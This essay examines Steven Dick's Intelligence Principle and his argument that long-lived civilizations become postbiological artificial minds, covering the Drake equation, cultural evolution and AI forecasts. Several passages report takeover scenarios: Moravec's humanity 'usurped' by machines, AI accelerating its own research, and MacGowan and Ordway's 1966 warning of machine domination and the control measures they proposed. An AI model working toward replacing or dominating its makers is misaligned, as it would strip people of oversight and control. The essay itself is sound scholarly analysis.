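# Steven J. Dick's Intelligence Principle of cultural evolution

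## Steven Dick and the problem the principle was meant to solve

In 2003 the American astronomer and historian of science Steven J. Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle, a claim about cultural evolution. Cultural evolution is the change over time in what societies know, make and do, which people pass on by learning rather than through their genes. In Dick's view, the drive to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind this change, and societies will improve intelligence as far as they can. From this he argued that civilizations that last long enough tend to become artificial minds or be replaced by them, and that most of the intelligence in the universe may already be artificial.

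Dick studied astrophysics at Indiana University and earned his doctorate there in the history and philosophy of science in 1977. He then spent 24 years as an astronomer and historian at the US Naval Observatory, according to a biography released by the U.S. House of Representatives (2013). He was NASA's chief historian from 2003 to 2009, an appointment NASA (2003) announced in October, some months after the principle appeared in print. His book *The Biological Universe* (1996) is a history of how twentieth-century scientists judged the chances of life beyond Earth. In *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), the paper that contains the principle, Dick starts from that book and asks whether the universe has moved beyond biology. A later NASA volume reprinted the paper as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*.

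### SETI and the Drake equation

SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly by listening for radio signals. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that radio telescopes could already pick up transmissions from other stars. The next year, the astronomer Frank Drake listened for signals from two nearby Sun-like stars with a 26-metre dish in Green Bank, West Virginia, for six hours a day from April to June, as Bertolami (2025) recounts in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*. More than six decades of searching have produced no evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence.

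In 1961 Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank on whether such listening was worthwhile. He wrote down a formula for N, the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Dick sorts the seven factors into three kinds.

| Factor | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Suitable stars formed each year | Astronomical |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | Astronomical |
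| ne | Planets per system fit for life | Astronomical |
| fl | Fraction of those planets where life appears | Biological |
| fi | Fraction of living planets where intelligence appears | Biological |
| fc | Fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology | Cultural |
| L | Lifetime of a technological civilization, in years | Cultural |

The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* explains the logic with Drake's comparison to a university, where the number of students is roughly the number of freshmen who arrive each year multiplied by the years each one stays. The first six factors give the number of new transmitting civilizations per year, which corresponds to the freshmen, and L corresponds to the years a student stays. The Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilization starts transmitting each year. If so, N equals L, and there would be 10,000 civilizations now if each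 lasts 10,000 years, or a hundred if each lasts a century.

Nearly everything therefore depends on L, the factor astronomers can do least to estimate. They have since found more than seven thousand planets around other stars, which helps them estimate the early terms, but L depends on what aliens do. In a later chapter, *Cosmic Evolution*, Dick described L as standing for the success or failure of cultural evolution.

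### What Dick thought SETI had left out

The founders of SETI, including Carl Sagan, Joseph Shklovskii, Barney Oliver and Drake, had concluded that any civilization they heard from would probably be older than ours. Dick objects that they expected civilizations millions of years ahead of us, yet pictured wiser versions of ourselves, still flesh and blood and still using radio. He finds this understandable, because SETI researchers can search only with the instruments they have, and so they favour the hypothesis on which those instruments would work. But that is a reason to search in a certain way, not evidence about what is out there. A few early SETI documents did discuss cultural evolution, but by Dick's account the field then ignored it for four decades.

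This criticism is a little harsh, since Shklovskii and Sagan closed their 1966 book, the standard work of the field, with a chapter on artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations. Dick mentions the chapter but thinks it was too general and was overlooked among the others. He also credits MacGowan and Ordway (1966), Davies (1995) and Shostak (1998) with raising the possibility of a universe of artificial minds before him. He claims working out the consequences of that idea as his own contribution.

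Dick thinks it was SETI's opponents who had reasoned on the right timescale. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used the Fermi paradox to argue that a civilization with space travel should fill the galaxy within a few million years, so the absence of extraterrestrials here means that none exist. Tipler assumed that self-reproducing machines, controlled by their biological makers, would do the colonizing, so he concluded that neither the makers nor the machines existed. Dick accepts the long timescale but not the conclusion. If extraterrestrials do exist, such machines become possible again, and over enough time they may have become the main form of intelligence.

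Dick calls this way of reasoning "Stapledonian", after the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon, whose novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937) follow minds and societies over cosmic spans of time. Historians think in thousands of years and geologists in billions. Astronomers cover the whole age of the universe but mostly study stars and galaxies. A Stapledonian thinker considers how biology and culture would develop over that same timescale.

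Dick's answer is the postbiological universe, in which most intelligence has become artificial. He still allows for biological intelligence, such as our own.

Dick's argument has three premises. The first is that civilizations could be billions of years old (his figures run from 1.7 to 8 billion). The second is that L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is more than 100 years and probably much more. The third is that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological minds.

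### How old, and for how long

Dick bases his estimate of how old intelligence could be on Earth's timetable. The universe is 13.7 billion years old. Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have formed within roughly the first billion years, and if Earth is any guide, intelligence needs about another five billion. The first intelligence would then have appeared about seven and a half billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy, whose oldest stars are younger. He compares these figures with three published estimates to get his range of ages.

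The estimates do not all measure the same thing. The low figure, 1.7 billion years, is the median age of living civilizations given by the astronomer Ray Norris in *How Old is ET?*. He assumed that stars like the Sun have formed steadily for ten billion years, and that civilizations arise five billion years after their star forms and die with it. The oldest civilizations in his model are about five billion years old. On those assumptions, ages should spread evenly between zero and five billion years, which gives a median of 2.5 billion, so his figure looks low even as a median. In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio calculated when dying stars released most of the universe's carbon, and inferred that civilizations would most likely emerge once the universe was more than about 10 billion years old. Dick turns this into a date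 of 3.7 billion years ago for the first civilizations, but Livio was estimating a likely time, and he warned that nothing in the argument implies that extraterrestrials exist.

One end of the range that Dick presents as a maximum age is a typical age. I doubt that a referee would worry much about this, and the argument easily survives it, because Dick needs other civilizations to be only thousands of years ahead of us, and they could be billions of years ahead.

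Later work supports the same conclusion. *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* cites a 2001 calculation by Charles Lineweaver that Earth-like planets elsewhere in the galaxy are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion. *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) places the peak epoch of life in the galaxy about five billion years ago.

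A civilization can reach an age of billions of years only if it survives that long, and there is almost no evidence about how long civilizations last. Our own is the only data point for L, the lifetime of a technological civilization. We have had radio for about a century, so L is at least 100 years. Sagan and Drake generally assumed a value near a million years, and some pessimists assumed 10,000. Dick concedes that beyond our single data point, estimates depend on temperament, which can change. Shklovskii became a pessimist late in life, partly because of political events in the Soviet Union.

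Dick still thinks L is probably large. To the common objection that civilizations rise and fall, and so cannot last more than a few thousand years, he replies that civilization as a whole has survived the fall of Rome and other particular civilizations over five thousand years. He expects that some part of it would survive even a nuclear war well enough to avoid starting over. Natural disasters are harder to dismiss. By the estimates he cites, an impact big enough to bring down civilization might come every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions. If nobody can prevent these, L lies between 100 years and tens of millions. If a civilization can prevent them, or has settled self-sufficiently in space, L could approach the billions of years in the age estimate.

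The reply about Rome is partly fair, but most of those five thousand years tell us little about the hazards of advanced technology. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, date technological society to the last 200 years or so. They also try to set an upper limit on L from the fact that we have not detected other civilizations. Suppose the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each of which can support life for five billion years and produces one technological civilization in that time. The number of civilizations alive at any moment is then a million times L divided by five billion, which equals one when L is 5,000 years. If L were much longer, other civilizations should exist now, and we have seen none. This limit depends on the assumption that every planet produces a civilization. If only one in a thousand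 does, the limit rises to five million years.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models possible futures for our own civilization, and only two of its scenarios avoid collapse entirely. It proposes reading L as periods of activity separated by silence. This fits Dick's picture of a civilization that survives its ups and downs, though his argument also requires its knowledge to survive them.

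One statistical point favours Dick: long-lived civilizations can be detected for longer, so a detected one is likely to be longer-lived than most. *Contact Inequality* (2020) finds that a civilization we detect will most likely be older than ours, provided that average lifetimes could be well above our present age. But nobody has measured L since Dick wrote. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which runs 100,000 simulations, still has to use a range of 100 to 10,000 years for the length of the technological phase.

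### Two models of culture and no theory

Dick can accept much of this uncertainty because culture changes quickly, on Earth already far faster than genes do. A few thousand years of cultural evolution could transform a civilization, whereas millions of years of biological evolution would yield only more advanced biology. The character of an old civilization therefore depends mostly on how cultures change, so he had to turn to the social sciences, where he found two broad models.

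In the Spencerian model, named after the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, societies advance through set stages from simple to complex and from lower to higher. In the Darwinian model, culture changes through variation, selection and transmission, with no set direction. For example, potters make slightly different pots, apprentices copy some potters more than others, and after a few generations the pots have changed without anyone planning the result.

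Dick reports that most social scientists have judged the Spencerian model too simple. In *Evolutionary theory in archaeological explanation*, Barton and Clark (1997) describe how the failure of such single-track schemes of progress, along with the excesses of social Darwinism, left many archaeologists wary of the word "evolution". The two camps also have partly different aims. *Bye-Bye, Baby! A Cultural Evolutionist's Response to Evolutionary Culture Theorists' Complaints* explains that Spencerians try to explain long-term cultural change, while the newer Darwinians seek a theory of culture in explicitly biological terms. This is awkward for Dick, because he asks a Spencerian question about where civilizations end up after a million years, when the Darwinian tools are more respectable.

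Those tools were also unfinished. Dick reviews the Darwinian theories of the day: sociobiology, which looks for the biological basis of social behaviour; theories in which genes and culture evolve together; and memetics, which treats ideas as units that copy themselves as genes do. The most careful, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's "dual inheritance" theory, used simple mathematical models from population genetics, but Boyd and Richerson accepted that it could not yet make quantitative predictions. Even enthusiasts for memetics admitted that it was far from a real science. Dick concludes that "a widely accepted theory or mechanism of cultural evolution is lacking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* likewise treats the importance of the subject as fairly settled, but the form its theories should take as still open.

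Even a good theory of cultural evolution might not have helped Dick. Biologists have a well-developed theory of natural selection but still cannot use it to predict what will evolve next, and he expects no better of a theory of culture, least of all for cultures on other planets. That left him with extrapolating present trends, helped by only the most general evolutionary ideas. But extrapolating genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology, space travel or artificial intelligence leads to a different future in each case. He needed a rule for deciding which trend would matter most over thousands of years, and it had to be general enough to hold for societies about which we know nothing. He adopted the Intelligence Principle, which he introduces as a way of sorting out priorities. Artificial intelligence ranks first under this principle because the other technologies can all serve intelligence.

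## What the principle says and how it borrows from natural selection

### Two claims in one sentence

In the 2003 paper, Dick defines the Intelligence Principle as the claim that the "central driving force" of cultural evolution is the effort to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

The first half of the principle is the claim that the pursuit of knowledge and intelligence changes societies more than anything else, including hunger, war, religion, fashion and trade. The second half is a prediction that a society with the means to increase intelligence will use them. Neither half implies the other, so each needs its own evidence. If competition for status drives most cultural change, the first half is false, but the prediction could still come true because ambitious parents might buy a safe drug that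 made their children more intelligent. And even if curiosity has driven most of history, a society could still ban the drug. Dick's conclusion about artificial minds depends mostly on the prediction.

Dick writes that any society with the opportunity to increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". The first part of this claim allows no exceptions, but with the quoted phrase Dick accepts that some societies may not increase their intelligence and warns that they will suffer for it. This weaker version is much easier to defend, but it requires something that harms those societies, which would normally be a rival that did increase its intelligence.

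Dick also weakens the first claim in the paper's conclusion, where he changes "the central" driving force to "a central" one and leaves out both knowledge and the prediction. This may just be loose writing, but if intelligence is one of several central forces, he needs a further reason to expect it to prevail over the others in the long run. Three years later, in *The Postbiological Universe*, a lecture for the International Astronautical Congress, Dick (2006) went back to "the central", though he conceded that cultural evolution goes "in many directions". He does not claim to have proved any of this, and in a popular article from his years as NASA's chief historian, he says that he does not make the wider argument for a postbiological universe with "deductive rigour".

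### From hominid brains to societies

Dick argues for the principle in one long paragraph. He starts with everyday life, where people, groups and societies try to know more in order to get ahead, and some succeed better than others. He then turns to the species, the level he mainly has in mind, and ties intelligence to the size and structure of the human brain. Larger brains and greater intelligence let *Homo sapiens* outcompete the other hominids, its extinct human-like relatives, and dominate the planet. Dick claims that "the same will hold true" in the cultural evolution of the species. If people fail to improve their intelligence, their knowledge will be inferior, and their culture may disappear when it faces a competitor such as artificial intelligence. He concludes that knowledge and intelligence have survival value in the Darwinian sense.

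Dick argues by analogy between biological and cultural evolution. Buskes (2013), in *Darwinism Extended*, surveys 150 years of such analogies and finds most of them flawed, because the people who drew them knew too little about evolution or misunderstood it. He thinks researchers have corrected these faults in recent decades, so there is nothing wrong with making the comparison. But Dick does not work out his own analogy. He leaves the mechanism to a future theory and names a few candidates, including group selection, in which whole groups compete and the better-equipped ones survive.

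The table tests Dick's comparison against the three parts of the Darwinian model: variation, selection and transmission.

| | Brains of early hominids | Knowledge in societies | Intelligence in societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Brain size and structure | What people know and can do | Very little, if all living humans share one brain capacity |
| What does selection favour? | Hominids that leave more offspring | Ideas that people copy, and societies that outlast their rivals | Nothing much, for lack of variation |
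| How do successors get it? | Through genes | Through teaching, imitation and writing | Through genes, not learning |

Knowledge fits the pattern fairly well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people survive partly through know-how that they learn from others and builds on earlier discoveries. The fit is weakest for selection, because people copy fashionable or comforting ideas as well as useful ones. Cultural selection favours whatever spreads, so it favours knowledge only when knowledge helps an idea or a society to spread. Lupisella's chapter *Cosmocultural Evolution*, in the NASA volume that reprinted Dick's paper, reports a warning from the memetics writer Susan Blackmore that ideas could go on replicating blindly and cause massive destruction.

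Intelligence, in Dick's species-level sense, fits a model of cultural selection badly, because a pupil can learn algebra from a teacher but cannot acquire the teacher's brain. If engineers could alter brains or build minds, they could try out different designs and copy the best ones. The comparison with the hominids might hold from that point on, but it would be a forecast about a technology, and the past few thousand years of culture would do little to support it.

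The hominids competed because they lived on the same planet and needed many of the same things. Human societies compete for the same reasons, but civilizations around different stars may never meet. Unless it builds a rival, a civilization alone on its planet has no outside competitor to threaten it if it stops advancing.

### Knowledge grew while brains stayed the same

On Dick's own dates, the capacity of the human brain cannot by itself explain why culture changed so much, or why it changed faster in some periods than in others. He says that this capacity has not changed in 100,000 years, and he places the "big bang of human culture", a phrase he takes from the archaeologist Steven Mithen, between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago. Culture therefore began its rapid growth at least 40,000 years after the brain reached its present capacity, and farming, writing and science came later still. Growing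 knowledge can explain these changes, because one discovery makes others possible.

The human brain was necessary for all this, since chimpanzees have had just as long and have not built cities. But that does not make it the driving force of culture, because oxygen was necessary too.

Dick treats intelligence as a means to knowledge when he writes that a society would increase its intelligence "and thereby knowledge". It is plausibly one such means, but there are others. Printing, schools and telescopes have all added to what societies know without improving anyone's brain, and a society that wanted only knowledge could keep investing in things like these. So even if the pursuit of knowledge is the main driver of culture, it does not follow that societies will improve intelligence whenever they can.

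A defender could use "intelligence" more broadly. A society with libraries and laboratories can solve problems that a band of hunters could not, even if its members are no cleverer, so in this sense intelligence has increased enormously. This makes the claim about causes seem much more plausible. But a society could then satisfy the principle by building more libraries, and the principle would no longer give us a reason to expect new kinds of mind. Dick never says which sense he means, and he treats defining intelligence as beyond the scope of his paper. When he later describes machines that reproduce themselves, he calls their intelligence cumulative because each machine passes on everything it knows, which again confuses the two senses.

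Dick's best defence is that he predicts improvements in intelligence only to the extent that people can make them. For most of the past 100,000 years nobody knew how to improve the brain, so the fact that it stayed the same is not evidence for or against his prediction. We can learn little about whether people would have improved it from a time when they couldn't.

### Whether intelligence keeps its survival value

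Intelligence may have helped our ancestors without being a permanent advantage. Galántai (2016) uses a quip by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke as an epigraph in *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse*: "It has yet to be proven that intelligence has any survival value."

A more developed version comes from Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002), in which future astrobiologists discover that no species they have studied stayed self-aware for its entire history. The astronomer Milan Ćirković took the idea seriously as a scientific hypothesis. In his essay on the novel, also titled *Permanence*, he explains that the idea rests on adaptationism, the view that natural selection accounts for most traits of living things. On this view, intelligence is a trait like camouflage, and a species keeps it only while it is useful.

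One of Schroeder's characters imagines humans moving into a swamp. With enough machinery they could live there, but over thousands or millions of years, wars, uprisings and breakdowns will make the machinery fail. The crocodiles will then take over again, because they only have to swim and eat. The character thinks the same will happen to consciousness, which evolved to deal with unforeseen situations. Once a species has mastered something, it can do it by instinct, as we throw a stone without working out its path. Eventually its descendants might need no conscious thought at all. Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005), in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, add that advanced technology reduces the pressure of natural selection on its owners. By producing such technology, intelligence could therefore remove the conditions that favoured it.

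If this is right, Dick's hominid example shows only that intelligence was an advantage during one period of Earth's history. Even that inference needs care, because the disappearance of the other hominids does not show, on its own, that they died out because they were less intelligent. Ćirković repeats the palaeontologist David Raup's complaint that explanations of extinction are often circular, because biologists conclude that a species was poorly adapted from the fact that it died out.

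Ćirković and his two co-authors think Schroeder's hypothesis is unlikely to explain why we see no extraterrestrials, and they cite Dick's paper in support. Some of their objections concern only this silence, not whether intelligence lasts. For instance, they make the good point that a civilization that lasted for millions of years should have left structures we could still detect.

Ćirković and colleagues' argument about intention does bear on Dick's principle. Unlike crocodiles, a civilization that foresaw its own decline could prepare layers of safeguards, each taking over when the earlier ones failed. Any single safeguard will fail eventually, but they see no reason why the whole system must, if the civilization keeps adding to it.

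This shows that a civilization could preserve its intelligence, though not that it would. Ćirković and colleagues hold that culture does not evolve in a Darwinian way, because its changes do not go equally in all directions. If foresight rather than selection preserves intelligence, the comparison with hominid evolution gives Dick's principle much less support. Dick could combine the two, with people aiming at improvements and competition sorting out the results, but he would then have to show that both operate in long-lived civilizations.

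The timescales favor Dick. Schroeder's species can travel between stars for millions of years before they lose their intelligence, whereas Dick expects artificial minds within about a thousand years of the first computers, so a civilization would have plenty of time to build them. These minds would not depend on genes, but they might still lose their intelligence. A self-copying probe needs only enough intelligence to find materials and make copies, so simple probes that copied themselves quickly could come to outnumber clever ones. Ćirković describes a related suggestion by Raup, that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication by ordinary natural selection, without intelligence. In a later review, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković still calls Schroeder's hypothesis intriguing but says it has many difficulties.

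### Other things a culture might want

Lupisella accepts that intelligence and technology have played a dominant role in human progress, but asks whether that is enough. He proposes a "post-intelligent" universe in which morality and creativity also shape culture. As technology makes people safer and more comfortable, caring for others requires less sacrifice, so they may do more of it and extend it to more beings. Once everyone was doing well enough, a civilization could turn to creativity, and perhaps to increasing the variety of things in the universe for its own sake. He admits that selfishness may be hard or impossible to escape.

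This is more a hope than a forecast. Lupisella suggests that culture "will, and should" go this way, but most of what he offers supports the "should". His proposal also relies on intelligence and technology to make caring easier. Still, it exposes a gap in Dick's case. Dick asserts that no other driving force of culture can be as fundamental or as strong as intelligence, but he gives no way to compare them. It is hard to see how to weigh curiosity against the religious motives that led people to build cathedrals, or the moral ones that helped to end legal slavery. Even the motive for becoming artificial is disputable. In Galántai's summary, the postbiological argument rests on the long life that non-biological minds would offer, which he says every being desires.

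The best argument for Dick's principle is that intelligence helps with almost any aim. A cathedral builder and a campaigner against slavery both have reason to want more of it, because both have problems to solve. But intelligence is then a shared means, and their aims are the driving force. People usually want a means only until they have enough of it. Someone who buys a ladder to mend a roof doesn't need a longer one once it reaches the roof. Dick says that what artificial minds did with their intelligence would presumably remain a question of values.

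### Teleology

A teleological explanation accounts for a process by the goal it is supposedly heading towards. Modern biologists do not explain evolution this way. Giraffes, for example, evolved long necks because those with longer necks left more offspring, not because evolution was aiming at tall trees. Dick invites the charge of teleology when he describes his principle as a hybrid of the Spencerian and Darwinian models. The principle has no fixed stages, but it implies a direction towards greater intelligence, and he calls the process "goal-oriented" because mind governs it.

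The theologian Ted Peters (2016) attacks ideas of this kind in *Outer space and cyber space*, where he asks what justifies astrobiologists in searching for machine intelligence in space. He finds that they rely on assumptions borrowed from transhumanism, the movement that hopes to take humans beyond their biological limits through technology. They assume that life on Earth will evolve towards postbiological intelligence, that extraterrestrials who have evolved for longer will be more advanced, that superintelligence is tied to uploaded brains and disembodied minds, and that a drive towards greater intelligence guides evolutionary progress. Peters considers all of these assumptions weak and the last the most important, because evolutionary biologists do not support the idea that evolution has an internal direction towards intelligence. Without that assumption, he argues, there is little to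 justify a search for beings more intelligent than ourselves.

Peters cites Paul Davies, Seth Shostak, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, but nothing by Dick. His main objection mostly doesn't apply to Dick's argument. Peters is right about biology, but Dick's claim is about culture, and Dick says he assumes no more than ordinary SETI researchers do about how often intelligence evolves. If it evolves very rarely, there will be fewer civilizations, but the principle could still hold for each of them. The assumption about older civilizations does apply to Dick, who needs the principle to show that they would be more advanced in intelligence, not merely different.

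A good reply to the general charge of teleology is that people's purposes are real causes in culture. If a government founds a university because it wants engineers, that earlier wish helps cause the founding. This ordinary causal explanation requires no purpose in the universe. Dick gives the same kind of explanation in his 2006 abstract, where he writes that extraterrestrials "will have sought the best way to improve their intelligence". The term "goal-oriented" is therefore harmless if the goals are the extraterrestrials' own.

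"Direction" is harder to defend, because many local purposes need not add up to one direction. Drivers who each want to get somewhere can together cause a traffic jam that none of them wants. Something similar happens with knowledge when a company pays for research but keeps the results secret, or a government funds laboratories but censors newspapers. Lupisella describes a weaker form of teleology, in which the nature of the universe produces directional trends without any divine plan. If Dick's principle applies wherever there is culture, it comes close to this view, and he needs to explain why the purposes of very different beings should add up in the same way on every planet.

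The historian Timothy Burke (2013) does not discuss Dick, but in *Teleology and the Fermi Paradox* he objects to the assumption that intelligent life tends towards technological complexity along a path that looks like modern Western history. He argues that the wheel may not have been inevitable even among humans. Forecasters at the end of the nineteenth century expected travel to keep getting faster and cheaper, and later ones almost entirely failed to foresee the personal computer. He compares sending self-replicating probes across the galaxy to a gigantic art project, which another species might never think of or might consider pointless.

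A reader replied under Burke's essay that species do not make such decisions once and for all. The reader argued that over millions of years some members of a species will try almost anything, and asked whether Burke would bet on any alien species never building a pyramid. This supports a modest version of Dick's prediction, that where people can improve intelligence, somebody eventually will. It does not show that the practice will last, since Egypt's kings built pyramids for about a thousand years and then stopped.

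Improvements in intelligence would become a long-term trend only if later generations kept them and added to them. Rivalry could cause this. If two states each feared falling behind the other, both might keep improving intelligence even though neither wanted a more intelligent planet. This is the strongest reading of Dick's warning that societies abstain from improving intelligence at their peril, and it doesn't assume that cultural evolution has a goal. But it applies only while the rivalry lasts, because a civilization that ended the rivalry by treaty or conquest could decide that it was intelligent enough.

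## From the principle to artificial minds

Even if every society raised its intelligence when it could, none would have to build artificial minds to do so. Dick names biotechnology, genetic engineering and AI as possible methods, and the Intelligence Principle does not imply that societies will choose any particular one. He needs further reasons to expect that societies will eventually build AI, and that machines will then become the main form of intelligence.

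### Why machines and not better brains

Dick thinks other technologies serve intelligence: biotechnology is a step toward AI, nanotechnology will help to build it efficiently, and space travel will spread it. Genetic engineering might also raise intelligence, but only as far as the structure of the human brain allows. He mentions no such limit for machines. A society that kept improving its intelligence would therefore improve brains as far as it could and then turn to machines.

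The remarks about other technologies add little. Space travel would spread any existing AI, but it could spread people too, and a society might develop nanotechnology mainly to cure diseases. The limit on brains matters much more, though Dick does not explain it. The human brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and the fastest nerve signals travel at only about a hundred metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a wire. Genetic engineers with a few thousand years might overcome some of these limits, but they would still have to grow each brain and wait for it to learn. An engineer can copy a program in minutes and move it to a bigger machine.

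So if machine intelligence is possible, machines would probably overtake brains, but they would not necessarily replace people. A society could build very intelligent machines and keep them as tools, as Tipler assumed when he imagined self-reproducing machines colonizing the galaxy for their makers. Such a society would have improved its intelligence, as the principle predicts, while its members remained biological.

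In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, Dick (2008) lists the assumptions behind his scenario: intelligence is the central driving force of culture, strong AI is possible, culture makes long-term progress, and artificial minds are not subject to cultural evolution. The last assumption is odd because in 2003 he expected artificial minds to keep evolving culturally, perhaps into something beyond AI. He does not list replacement, although his scenario depends on it as much as on the other assumptions.

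*Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?*, Universe Today's summary of a later paper by Dick, gives a shorter argument. Intelligent life makes increasingly sophisticated tools, which eventually lead to AI that surpasses its makers. This argument doesn't require anyone to want more intelligence. For example, a company that wants cheaper bookkeeping pays for a better program, its competitors do the same, and the programs improve. This is easier to believe than a general drive towards intelligence, but it makes the Intelligence Principle partly redundant, because ordinary commercial motives would be enough to produce such AI.

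### Strong AI and the forecasts

Dick uses "strong AI" to mean the position that people can build machines functionally equal to human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle, whom Dick cites to show that the matter is disputed, used the term in 1980 for the stronger claim that a computer with the right program would literally understand things. Searle rejected that claim, arguing that someone who knew no Chinese could follow rules for arranging Chinese characters and give sensible answers without understanding a word. His objection does not apply to Dick's version, which requires only that machines can do what human intelligence does.

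Dick argues that strong AI will prove "increasingly true in direct proportion to the time available", and that extraterrestrials have had plenty of time. But more time helps only if strong AI is possible; a million years of work would not produce a perpetual motion machine. Dick therefore relies on three forecasters who thought human-level machines were only decades away, or a century at most.

The robotics pioneer Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that within a century machines would become as complex as we are and then far surpass us. He expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", much as RNA or DNA may have taken over from a simpler system, such as clay, early in the history of life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) expected a friendlier takeover, in which people choose to have their brains scanned and live on as software. Frank Tipler, the physicist who had argued that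 extraterrestrials do not exist, wrote in 1994 that "in about thirty-odd years" we should be able to make a machine at least as intelligent as a human. He did not necessarily foresee a takeover, and thought such machines would improve our lives.

Dick cites Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil in support of a postbiological universe, but Tipler's work supports only the claim about strong AI. Dick relies on Moravec and Kurzweil for the claim that AI will replace humans, and they disagree about whether people will be pushed out or leave by choice.

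Tipler's forecast is the easiest to check, because "thirty-odd years" from 1994 means roughly 2025 to the early 2030s. In November 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress by how much time people need for the tasks a model can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this time had been doubling about every four months, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

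Models do worse on tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America also describes two tests by METR, the non-profit that made these measurements. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot design a useful test for other machines is hard to place on any single scale of intelligence. Tipler was right if the definition is based on mathematics. Machines do not yet meet a definition that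 requires good judgment in every field, but his forecast still has several years to run.

A decade either way hardly matters to Dick's argument, since he allows a thousand years. Strong AI in his functional sense is a far safer premise now than it was in 2003. AI has also begun to speed up its own development, much as he expected of machines that build better versions of themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this at one leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. None of this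 shows whether machines will replace people or keep working for them.

### The timetable

Dick turns the forecasts into a timetable based on L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, which he counts here from the first electronic computers.

| L in years | Stage | What Dick expects |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Too little time to design, build and launch intelligent machines |
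| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid | Cyborgs and genetically engineered humans |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | A transition to AI, "almost certainly" |

L is a lifetime, but the table works better as a list of ages, because a civilization that lasts 5,000 years passes through every stage. Ours built its first electronic computers about 80 years ago, so it is still in the top row.

Dick allows a thousand years for the change, ten times as long as Moravec did, but he does not calculate the figure. He admits that nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, because the basic concepts did not exist, and that the next thousand years will bring concepts just as unfamiliar to us. He still expects AI to be a predominant factor in the year 3001, unless there is a change in thought as great as the origin of Western science. This is a large exception, because such a change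 has happened once in the past thousand years.

### One civilization in a million

From the timetable Dick concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological. Suppose that civilizations arise at a steady rate, that each lasts a billion years, and that each spends its first thousand years as flesh and blood. At any moment the biological share is then

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

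Dick does not vary these numbers. The variations below are not his, but they use the same method.

| Assumption changed | Biological share |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 99% of civilizations die at 1,000 years | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Every civilization waits a million years before turning to AI | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% of long-lived civilizations never turn to AI | About 1 in 100 |
| Every civilization dies at 10,000 years | 1 in 10 |

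Early deaths matter little because the artificial stage lasts so much longer than the biological one. A hundred new civilizations would together spend 100,000 years in the biological stage. If 99 of them then died, the survivor would still spend almost a billion years as an artificial civilization, about 10,000 times as long. Biological civilizations would outnumber artificial ones only if fewer than about one in a million survived their first thousand years, or if the survivors did not last long either.

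Refusal has a much larger effect. If all hundred civilizations last a billion years and one never turns to AI, that one remains biological and makes up 1% of the total. Adding the high death rate barely changes this share, because deaths reduce the refusers and the converts in the same proportion. For the biological share to stay near one in a million, no more than about one long-lived civilization in a million can refuse permanently. Dick's figure can therefore hold despite a very high death rate, but only if the Intelligence Principle has almost no exceptions.

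Dick could give up the figure and keep his main conclusion, because most intelligence would still be artificial if a third of long-lived civilizations refused to become so. Delay would not weaken the conclusion much either. Even if every civilization waited a million years, 99.9% of those alive at any moment would be artificial. Restraint could undermine his conclusion if it were both common and permanent.

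### Could a civilization hold back?

The idea of holding machines back is older than Dick's paper. MacGowan and Ordway warned in 1966 that any society that built highly intelligent automata would have to accept complete domination by them. They thought the only way to prevent this was to keep the machines well below their makers in intelligence and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals.

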